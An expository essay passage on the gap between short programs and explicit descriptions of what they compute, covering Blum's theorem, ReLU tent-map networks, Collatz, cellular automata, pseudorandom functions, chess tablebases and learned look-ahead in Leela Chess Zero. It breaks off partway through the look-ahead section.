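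1. Go through the cautious programs that are longer than a billion characters, comparing each with every shorter cautious program on more and more inputs.
2. Stop as soon as one of them has differed from every shorter program on at least one input. Call it P.
3. Run P on the input the user has given.

Every comparison finishes, because cautious programs always halt. The search eventually succeeds, because the cautious language can compute infinitely many functions but has only finitely many programs of a billion characters or fewer, so some function's shortest program is longer than that. No cautious program shorter than P computes the same function as P. But the general program also computes it, and its instructions, including an interpreter for the cautious language, fit into a small fraction of a billion characters.

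The same argument works for numbers other than a billion. A program can specify 10^(10^100) in a few characters, and the shortest cautious program would then be longer than that. For any increasing computable f, we can set the threshold to f(m), where m is larger than the length of the whole general program. Such an m always exists because writing a larger m adds only a few digits to the program.

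The same argument works for any language if all its programs halt and a computer can list them. It fails for general languages because a comparison might run forever. Hartmanis and Hopcroft conclude that conditional jumps, which send a program to a different instruction when a condition holds, can make programs for primitive recursive functions drastically shorter, even though these functions can be computed without them.

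Blum's theorem has the same weaknesses as the time-limited construction of Daylight and colleagues. Its functions have no practical use, and their short programs would take far too long to run. The cautious language is also explicit for only one question, whether a program halts. There is still no general procedure for deciding whether two cautious programs compute the same function.

### Folding a line with a small network

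The gap is easier to see in neural networks, because we can draw it. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A network built from ReLUs computes a piecewise linear function, which means that its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. A list of the regions, with the formula for each, is an explicit description of the function. We can use it, for example, to find the function's largest output by comparing the largest outputs from each region.

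Consider a tiny network with one input x, between 0 and 1:

```
T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)
```

If x is at most 1/2, the second term is zero and the output is 2x. If x is larger, the output is 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so mathematicians call T the tent map. Six numbers specify T: an input weight, a bias and an output weight for each of its two ReLUs.

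We can build a deeper network by feeding the output of one copy into the next. An input of 0.3 becomes 0.6 after one copy, 0.8 after two and 0.4 after three. For each depth, the table lists the formula for each piece from left to right, with all pieces of equal width.

| Copies (k) | Numbers in the network | Linear pieces | Output on each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2x; 2 − 2x |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 4x; 2 − 4x; 4x − 2; 4 − 4x |
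| 3 | 18 | 8 | 8x; 2 − 8x; 8x − 2; 4 − 8x; 8x − 4; 6 − 8x; 8x − 6; 8 − 8x |

Each added copy of T doubles the number of pieces because T runs through every value from 0 to 1 twice, once going up and once coming down. Putting another T in front of the existing copies therefore makes the network's graph trace their zigzag twice, the second time in reverse. A network with k copies has 6k numbers and 2^k pieces, so 20 copies give 120 numbers and 1,048,576 pieces.

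A shallow network, with all its ReLUs in a single layer, must be about as large as the list of pieces. Each ReLU adds at most one bend to the graph, and a zigzag with 2^k pieces has 2^k − 1 bends, so the layer needs at least 2^k − 1 ReLUs. For the zigzag with 20 copies, that is more than a million.

But this function can also be described briefly in a different language, without the list. The output of k copies is the distance from 2^k · x to the nearest even whole number. For example, when x = 0.3 and k = 3, 2^k · x is 2.4 and the nearest even number is 2, so the output is 0.4.

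This formula fails if we move the peak of each tent off centre, by a different amount in each copy. The zigzag becomes irregular, but it still has 2^k pieces, because each tent rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as before. Some questions are still easy to answer from the layers. For example, exactly 2^k inputs produce an output of 1/3, because each copy doubles the number of inputs that lead to a given value between 0 and 1. So the number of pieces in a network determines how long one kind of description must be, but it doesn't show whether the network is hard to understand.

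The size of the explicit description also depends on which inputs the network can receive. Suppose a computer stores x to 53 binary places. With the original tent map, k copies turn any whole-number multiple of 1/2^k into 0 or 1, and one more copy turns both of these into 0. A chain of 54 copies therefore returns 0 for every input the computer can store. Its function is constant on that computer, even though it has about 18 quadrillion pieces on the full line.

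These weights were chosen deliberately, and training need not produce anything like them. The example proves that a small network can have a huge number of linear pieces, but it doesn't prove that trained networks usually do.

### Short descriptions and easy questions

The same tension between length and ease of use exists throughout knowledge compilation. Bova (2016), in *SDDs Are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, calls it "an unavoidable trade-off between succinctness and tractability". A language that allows shorter descriptions usually makes some questions harder to answer from them. But the paper also proves that a better language can sometimes make descriptions much shorter with almost no loss of tractability.

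Bova's example is a variant of the hidden weighted bit function, which is easy to program. A program counts the 1s in the input and, if there are i of them, returns the ith bit, or 0 if there are none. For 0110 the count is two, so the output is the second bit, 1. Bryant proved that every OBDD for the hidden weighted bit function is exponentially large. The count isn't final until the whole input has been read, so an OBDD has to store a great many of the bits as it reads them.

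A sentential decision diagram (SDD) can branch on the result of a whole test, not just on a single bit. For the hidden weighted bit function, each test has the form "there are exactly i 1s, and the ith bit is 1" or "there are exactly i 1s, and the ith bit is 0". Only one test can succeed for a given input, and which one succeeds determines the output. There are about 2n tests, and each has an OBDD whose size grows with n², so the size of the whole SDD grows with n³. According to Bova, all the key questions that can be answered quickly using an OBDD can also be answered quickly using an SDD. So for this function, the exponential length comes from the OBDD language and isn't needed to answer those questions quickly.

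Some neural networks have no description that is both short and easy to query, even in the language of free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs). An FBDD reads each bit at most once on any path, but different paths may read the bits in different orders. FBDDs include both OBDDs and decision trees. Bollig reports a proof that an FBDD for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^((n−9)/4) nodes, with the exponent rounded down. For 256-bit numbers, that is more than 2 × 10^18. A ReLU network can imitate the school multiplication circuit gate by gate, since ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y" for bits, and 1 − x computes "not x". Some networks of moderate size therefore have no FBDD of practical size, and this result also requires no unproved assumption.

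For other languages, the best evidence comes from how hard the questions are to answer from the network itself. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied four questions about models that take bits as inputs and return yes or no:

- Can we change the model's answer for this input by flipping at most k bits?
- Do these particular bits of the input guarantee the answer, whatever the others are?
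- Is there any set of at most k bits that guarantees it?
- With some bits fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes?

They compared FBDDs, perceptrons (networks with no hidden layer) and multilayer ReLU networks. A question is easy for a type of model if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and #P-complete if it is among the hardest problems that involve counting such solutions.

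| Question | FBDD | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k flips change the answer? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these bits guarantee the answer? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Do any k bits guarantee it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP contains questions for which a "no" is quick to check, for example by showing one way of filling in the other bits that changes the answer. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if we could answer NP questions instantly, and researchers believe it is larger than NP.

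Multilayer networks are at least as hard as the other two models on every question, and a few layers are enough to make them so. But the table doesn't put the simpler models in a clear order. Decision trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret, yet finding a smallest set of bits that guarantees a tree's answer is already NP-complete. For perceptrons the same task is easy, while exact counting is hard. (An efficient algorithm can count approximately for perceptrons, but probably not for multilayer networks.)

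Barceló and colleagues also found that the first question is easier to answer, in a certain technical sense, for networks with six layers than for networks with 36. This result applies to networks whose weights have few digits, and it assumes an unproved conjecture about circuits of majority gates.

These results, like the earlier ones on circuits, concern the worst cases of each size, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They rule out a method that answers these questions quickly for every network. They therefore also rule out quickly converting every network into a language that makes the questions easy.

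Barceló and colleagues proved that the questions are complete for their classes, but the conclusion that multilayer networks have no polynomial-time method for them requires P ≠ NP, which remains open. The conclusion that the third question is harder for multilayer networks than for FBDDs also requires Σ₂ᵖ to be larger than NP. Until recently, researchers might have gone further and argued from the Exponential Time Hypothesis that some of these questions take exponential time. But Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that an AI system from OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. A method that is much faster than trying every input, though still slower than polynomial, would be compatible with everything in the table.

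## Programs whose results are found only by running them

For many short programs, nobody has found a short explicit description of what they compute or proved that none exists. People learn what these programs do by running them. Years of failed attempts to find a shortcut do not show whether one exists.

### The Collatz step count

This program takes a whole number n and counts how many steps it needs to reach 1:

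```
steps = 0
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    otherwise:    n = 3n + 1
    steps = steps + 1
print steps
```

Starting from 26, the numbers are 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which makes 10 steps. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps and goes as high as 9,232, while 28 takes only 18. *A006577* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists 18 steps for both 29 and 30, and 106 for 31.

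Parts of this pattern have an explanation. The number 2^k takes k steps because the program halves it k times. The counts for 28 and 29 agree because both numbers reach 22 after three steps (28, 14, 7, 22 and 29, 88, 44, 22). The counts for 8k + 4 and 8k + 5 agree for every k from 1 up, since both numbers reach 6k + 4 after three steps. A program can also save time by taking several steps at once. If we count 3n + 1 and the halving that always follows it as one move, the last ten binary digits of n determine the next ten moves, so a table with 1,024 entries lets the program jump ahead by ten moves. But this only divides the work by a constant. Nobody knows a general method for finding the count without following the sequence down to 1.

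The Collatz conjecture holds that every starting number eventually reaches 1. If it is false, the program runs forever on some inputs. Computers have checked every number up to about 2.36 × 10^21. ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics, still listed the conjecture as open in late October 2026. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) repeats Paul Erdős's remark that mathematics may not be ready for such problems. That could change quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

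In September 2026 Lech Mazur published a proof, checked in Lean, that a positive fraction of Collatz starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. For numbers around 27 this limit is about 34 steps; 26 reaches 1 well within it, while 27 takes far longer. The theorem describes the function as a whole but does not give the step count of any particular number.

In 1972 John Conway considered a broader family of rules, which multiply n by a fraction chosen according to n's remainder after division by some fixed number. He proved that no general procedure can decide, for every such rule and starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. This result doesn't settle the question for any single rule, including the original one.

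### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than carrying out the steps. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update together, step by step. Each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways and a rule must give a new colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Reading the eight new colours as a binary number gives each rule its name.

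Rule 15 is reducible. It gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so after t steps a cell has the starting colour of the cell t places to its left, reversed if t is odd. We can therefore find a cell's colour after a million steps by checking one cell in the first row.

Rule 30 is almost as short. A cell becomes black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) is black. Starting from a single black cell, written as 1, the first rows are:

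```
step 0        1
step 1       111
step 2      11001
step 3     1101111
step 4    110010001
```

The middle column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and passes the standard tests of randomness. Nobody has yet proved whether it ever starts repeating, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an introduction to the problem from an independent research project. Wolfram has offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column. One is whether finding its nth cell must take work at least proportional to n, so irreducibility is still a conjecture even for Wolfram's favourite example.

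More is known about Rule 110. Under this rule, a cell becomes white if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it and its right neighbour are both white. Otherwise it becomes black. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation with a suitable first row. So no procedure can decide, for every first row, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 for a given number of steps is P-complete. This means that if many processors working in parallel could make the prediction in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. The result also doesn't rule out an ordinary program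 that predicts t steps with far fewer than the roughly t² cell updates that simulation takes.

For some specially designed automata, we can prove without any unproved assumption that no large shortcut exists. With more than two colours, we can build an automaton in which each step imitates one step of a general-purpose computer. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that computers can solve more problems when they have much more time. If we could always find a cell's colour at step t in time polynomial in the length of the starting pattern and the number of digits in t, we could do exponentially long computations in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out. However, the proof only rules out a shortcut that works for every starting row, and some rows may be easy to predict. Under Rule 110, for example, an all-white row stays white forever.

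Irreducibility therefore depends on the rule, the set of starting rows and the question asked, and it comes in degrees. A proof that nobody can always predict exact colours gives little information about how hard it is to predict something less detailed.

### Functions that look random

Cryptographers want short programs whose outputs nobody can predict. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined a pseudorandom function as a family of functions, one for each secret key, that passes a certain test. Anyone who has the key can compute its function quickly. In the test, an observer chooses inputs, sees the outputs, and must say whether they came from a member of the family with a randomly chosen key or from a truly random function. The family is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time observer does noticeably better than guessing.

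Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali also showed how to build one from a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random string of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones:

```
value = key
for each bit b of the input:
    if b = 0: value = left half of G(value)
    otherwise: value = right half of G(value)
print value
```

For the input 011, the program keeps the left half of the first output of the generator G, then the right half of the second and third outputs. With 128-bit keys and inputs, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, but computing any one output takes only 128 uses of G. The security proof replaces G's outputs with truly random strings, one level at a time. An observer who could tell the finished function from a random one could also detect one of these replacements, and so could tell G's outputs from random strings.

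Someone who can only submit inputs to a pseudorandom function learns nothing useful about the outputs they haven't yet seen. A ReLU network can imitate any logic circuit, so it could contain one of these functions. Researchers would then find no pattern in the network's behaviour, however many tests they ran, yet anyone who found the key in the weights could compute every output. Even without the key, an observer can safely say that about half of all outputs start with a 1, because otherwise counting first digits would be enough to tell the function from a random one.

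Pseudorandom functions exist only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse: given the output for a random input, no efficient method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. The observer of a one-way function has the whole program and can run it on any input, but still can't answer this simple question about the function. If P = NP, one-way functions can't exist, because it is quick to check whether a proposed input gives the right output. A proof that one-way functions exist would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. No one has proved that yet, so cryptographers rely on functions that have withstood attack.

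Finzi and colleagues tested a related case with Rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to reverse. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on pairs of rows eight steps apart. The models reached the theoretical optimum when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but fell short of it by a consistent margin when predicting the earlier row from the later one. This result covers only one kind of network and one kind of training, and a cleverer method might close the gap.

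### A shortcut that turned up

The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how risky it is to conclude that no shortcut exists just because nobody has found one. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2^n attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

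Two AI companies refuted it in October 2026. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as follows, where m is the number of conditions:

```
(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))
```

The notation O(...) leaves out constant factors. In the exponent, n is multiplied by log log n / √(log n), which tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. The other refutation is in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process. Both algorithms count all the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a simpler refutation that appeared within a month.

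Much of the case for such conjectures had been that many capable people had looked for fast algorithms and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces its author's notes from about two years earlier on why people believed several conjectures of this kind. For each conjecture, the notes list these failures as the first reason, worth mentioning but "not mathematical evidence". For P ≠ NP, the notes add a reason that the author finds more compelling, which is that a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem like 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The author regrets that nothing similar supports the conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero.

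The new algorithm is no help in practice. The factor in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, and taking logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.66 for 2^100 variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound simply tries every assignment unless the variables and conditions number at least 2^131,071, far more than any computer could store.

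Fortnow also points out that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true, even though it no longer supports them. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. So a shortcut can exist in theory even when the best anyone can do is still to run the program or try every case.

### Coarse descriptions of unpredictable rules

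We can sometimes predict a system well by asking for less detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld demonstrated this for cellular automata in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). They divided the row of cells into blocks of equal size and gave each block a single colour that depended only on the cells inside it. They looked for a simple rule that would predict the colours of the blocks without further information about the cells. Such a rule always predicts the block colours correctly, but it leaves out some of what happens inside the blocks.

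Rule 146, for example, makes a cell black if the three cells above it are all black, or if only the left one or only the right one is. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of three, call a block black only if all its cells are black, and look at every third row. Then a block is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black three steps earlier. Checking the cases shows that three adjacent cells can all be black only if the five cells above them (the same three and one more on each side) were all black. Repeating this for the two rows before that takes us to seven cells and then nine, which make up the block and its two neighbours.

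The coarse rule, Rule 128, is easy to predict. A solid stretch of black blocks loses one block at each end every time we look, so a stretch of 1,001 blocks shrinks to one block after 500 looks and disappears after 501. We can predict this without simulating any of the 1,503 steps of Rule 146, though we learn almost nothing about the cells outside the solid stretches.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried blocks of up to four cells and found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. These included Rule 110, so a rule can be universal and still be predictable at a coarser level. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Larger blocks might work for these, so Rule 30 may still have a shortcut that nobody has found.

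A coarse description is useful only if it keeps the information we want. For example, knowing the colours of the blocks may not be enough to work out whether a particular cell will be black at step 1,503.

### Why less computing power can require a longer model

Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. They call this quantity epiplexity. The observer describes the data in two parts, a program P that assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a code that identifies the actual outcome. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits to encode, and in general an outcome x takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits. For a time limit T, the definition is:

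```
P*  = the program, among those that run within time T, that minimises
      |P| + average of log2(1 / P(x))
S_T = |P*|                          (epiplexity)
H_T = average of log2(1 / P*(x))    (time-bounded entropy)
```

A thousand tosses of a fair coin have a time-bounded entropy of about 1,000 bits but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can give every toss a probability of one half. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the same values, because it looks just as random to an observer with limited time and without the seed.

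To estimate these quantities, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes on three cellular automata. The input was a row of 64 cells, and the target was the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Quickly reached the best possible predictions |
| 30 | High | Almost none | Made no progress |
| 54 | Medium | High | Kept improving with more computing |

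The result for Rule 15 is what we would expect from its shortcut. After 48 steps, each cell has the colour that started 48 places to its left, because an even number of reversals cancels out. All three rules are equally short and take the same work to simulate for 48 steps, but only Rule 54 gave the models a lot to learn. These estimates depend on the networks, so "almost none" for Rule 30 means that these models learned almost no structure, and other methods might find some.

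A second experiment compared models that predicted the final row of Rule 54 directly with models that generated the intermediate rows first. With little compute, the direct models gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Past a threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct models had been learning a growing catalogue of moving patterns and collisions, while the step-by-step models could apply the short rule repeatedly. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' performance and did not observe the mechanism directly.

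Conway's Game of Life shows how a catalogue of patterns and their behaviour can help us predict a program's result. The game uses a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One small pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If a glider is alone on the board, we can say at once that it will have moved a million cells diagonally after four million steps. To predict a crowded board this way, we would need a catalogue of many kinds of object and what happens when they collide. The catalogue would be longer than the rules of the game, but using it may take much less work than running the game.

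The best model for an observer with limited time can be longer than the program that produced the data, because the observer doesn't have time to run that program and has to store results they would otherwise compute. Finzi and colleagues didn't test the Game of Life, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved it fits their formal definition of emergence. They proved that epiplexity can grow without limit if one-way functions exist, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic in the size of the data. The evidence for larger amounts of epiplexity comes from experiments.

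Hidden information can have a similar effect. In another test, Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the model. Producing the data was as easy as before, but predicting it now required working out what the hidden cells might be. The models reached the best possible score, and their epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells. The computation they needed also grew exponentially with that number, as we would expect if they had to consider every combination of values for the hidden cells.

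### Training code as a description of a network

Training a neural network takes a short program and produces a long result. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They and their students understand the code and can inspect every weight and activation, but they can't explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through the rules by which they learn, and suggest that neuroscientists should study learning and development in brains for the same reason.

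Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on how far a skill can be compressed. Three rules are enough for a player never to lose at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any few rules leave a lot still to learn. They expect the same of any system that deals with the everyday world, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A model with such knowledge has to store it, so the model can't be very small.

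The code for an image classifier is only part of a description of the trained network. To reproduce the weights, we also need the training images, their labels, and the random numbers that set the starting weights. Without those random numbers, the code and data describe a range of networks that different runs could produce. We can use them to explain why such networks tend to have certain properties, but not to determine which mistakes a particular network will make.

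The recipe for AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone, lacks only the random numbers. Finzi and colleagues stress that with limited computing power, having this recipe is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. The recipe determines the program's policy, its choice of move in every position, but we would have to repeat the training to find even one of those choices. The weights take up megabytes but give an answer quickly.

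Finzi and colleagues also used training to measure how much structure a network has absorbed. Adding up the size of the weights can greatly overstate it, especially for a large network trained on little data, so they instead encoded a training run in which a student network learns from examples generated by a teacher network. Encoding each step takes roughly the number of bits needed to describe how the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, and replaying the steps reproduces the student exactly. By this measure, models trained on web text absorbed the most structure, followed by those trained on chess games and then those trained on small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. These results fit Lillicrap and Kording's view that networks get much of their content from the world, but they also show that the size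 of a dataset is a poor guide to how much a network learns from it.

Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether someone will find a compact language for describing trained networks. They say a useful one would let people write a capable network without training it. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with Breakout but not with handwritten digits, so the answer may depend on the task.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that training finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and that we shouldn't expect a general explanation of how they work, only partial ones. His evidence comes from simplified systems he trained by making random changes and keeping those that didn't make the results worse. In one, a cellular automaton, each cell could follow either Rule 4 or Rule 146 at each step, and the goal was a pattern that survived for exactly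 50 steps. Random changes found many solutions, most with no mechanism he could recognise.

But Wolfram also found that he could build a short, understandable solution to this kind of task by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place. Random changes normally missed it. The other solutions were therefore complex because of how the search found them, not because the task required it. Wolfram saw no mechanism in those solutions, but this is weak evidence that they have none, since he judged mainly by looking at pictures of the cells.

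## Search: a short procedure, a short goal and a long list of moves

Many programs that play games or plan routes choose their actions by search. They try possible actions, score the outcomes and pick the action that scores best. We can describe such a program by its search procedure, its goal or its policy. For chess, the procedure takes a few lines and the goal takes one word, "win", but the policy pairs every possible position with a move.

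The basic search procedure for two-player games is minimax, which gives every position a value:

```
value(position):
    if the game is over: return 1 if I won, 0 for a draw, −1 if I lost
    if it is my turn:    return the largest value among the positions I can move to
    otherwise:           return the smallest value among the positions
                         my opponent can move to
```

When it is the program's turn, it moves to a position with the largest value. Taking the smallest value on the opponent's turns assumes that the opponent plays perfectly. The rules of chess eventually force every game to end, so these few lines, together with the rules and a way of breaking ties, determine a perfect move for every position. But no computer could finish the calculation from the starting position, and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

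Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used chess to explain what he wanted from a theory of a computation. He wrote that "Take the opponent's king" defines the goal of the game but hardly characterises the problem of achieving it. In a footnote he granted that exhaustive search solves chess in principle, but he was interested in the pieces of computation that people apply to the game. He wanted a theory that works for some class of chess games, and evidence that the games we play belong to that class. Neither a statement of the goal nor minimax provides this.

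### Endings that computers have solved

When only a few pieces are left, computers can finish the calculation. They work backwards from checkmate and store the result for every position in an endgame tablebase:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark a position as lost if the player to move is in checkmate.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
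4. Mark a position as lost if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program looks up that position's result in a smaller table it has already finished.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed a tablebase for seven pieces, including the two kings, in 2018. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, according to revoof's announcement on the chess website Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Generating it took five months on a machine with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. In the longest ending, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (turns by one player) before White makes a winning capture.

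With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a 63-tebibyte (about 69-terabyte) partial table from 2025. It covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote before a capture, so play stays inside this set until a capture leads to the seven-piece tables, and a computer can solve the set without the other eight-piece positions. The set contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games. Complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

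A tablebase is an explicit description of perfect play for questions about single positions, because a few look-ups give the result and a good move. It is more than a million times longer than the program that generates it. That ratio is based on the smallest tablebase anyone has made, which takes 18.4 terabytes. An earlier set of seven-piece tables, which recorded a different measure of distance to a win, took about 100 terabytes, and nobody has proved that 18.4 terabytes is the minimum.

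People know much shorter descriptions for some endings. King and queen against a lone king has roughly 37,000 positions with White to move, yet beginners can learn in a few minutes a method that wins it. The method often takes more moves than necessary, but it still wins. A person who only wants to win can use any winning policy, and one of these may be far easier to describe than the fastest.

Other endings have been harder to treat this way. Chess players long believed that a king and knight could often draw against a king and two bishops. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops usually win, though it can take them 66 moves. The AI researcher Donald Michie and the endgame expert John Roycroft tried to turn such results into rules that a person could learn. Roycroft studied the bishops' ending at length but didn't find a complete set of rules for winning it. Michie also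 worked on automating the task. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports on a project about developing human concepts from examples, whose subjects included chess endings. One of the project's methods was structured induction, in which an expert splits a problem into parts and a program derives a decision tree for each part. The grandmaster John Nunn later analysed more than twenty solved endings in three books, and was confident that explanations would keep improving. A complete table doesn't supply a short set of rules for the bishops' ending, but nobody has shown that no such set exists.

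### What a goal lets us predict

Suppose a chess program's only goal is to win, meaning that it searches for winning moves, and it is much stronger than its opponent. We can predict that it will probably win, but not which moves it will play. If we could predict all its moves, we could play as well as it does by making the moves we predicted. To predict the result, we need to know not only the program's goal but also that it is the stronger player, which we usually learn from its past games.

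Even perfect programs with the same goal can choose different moves. Lichess lists several ways to measure how close a win is. One counts the moves to checkmate, and another counts the moves to checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion, whichever comes first. Suppose White's queen can either give a check that leads to mate on the second move or take a rook, which delays mate until the third. A program using the first measure gives check, while one using the second takes the rook.

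Most chess programs can't search to the end of the game, so they stop at some depth and estimate who is ahead. Suppose a program counts a pawn as 1 point, a queen as 9 and checkmate as 1,000. It can take a pawn with its queen or make a quiet rook move, and the table gives the program's score as each line of play continues.

| Line of play | After 1 half-move | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
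| Queen takes pawn, opponent takes queen, program gives checkmate | 1 | −8 | 1,000 |
| Queen takes pawn, opponent leaves the queen alone, queen retreats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rook moves, opponent waits, program waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a depth of one half-move, the program takes the pawn, because 1 is more than 0. At a depth of two, minimax counts the opponent's best reply, which is to take the queen, so taking the pawn is worth −8 and the program moves its rook instead. At a depth of three, the search reaches the checkmate that follows if the opponent takes the queen. The opponent's best reply is now to leave the queen alone, so taking the pawn is worth 1 and the program takes it again. The goal, the procedure and the scores are the same at all three depths.

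The move also depends on the scores. If a programmer typed 12 instead of 1 for the pawn, the two-move search would give up its queen for a pawn, because 12 − 9 = 3 is more than 0. Someone who knew only that the program was built to win would not expect that. To predict the move, we need to combine the scores, the depth limit and the possible replies, which means running the search ourselves.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

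In these examples a programmer wrote the search, but some neural networks have learned to look ahead without being programmed to. The best-studied is the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself. The engine combines a search program with a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search examined most, so the network plays well even without the search program.

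Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network on its own considers future moves. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 online puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each has a single best line of play, which includes Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's follow-up. They ran three tests:

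- They changed a detail of the board that affected Leela's choice, then copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, copying the square where the follow-up would land reduced the odds of the correct move by an average amount that would lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the current move lands, no other square had nearly as large an effect.
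- They set a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million that control how information passes between squares. This number governs the link from the follow-up's landing square to the current move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it reduced the odds by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%.
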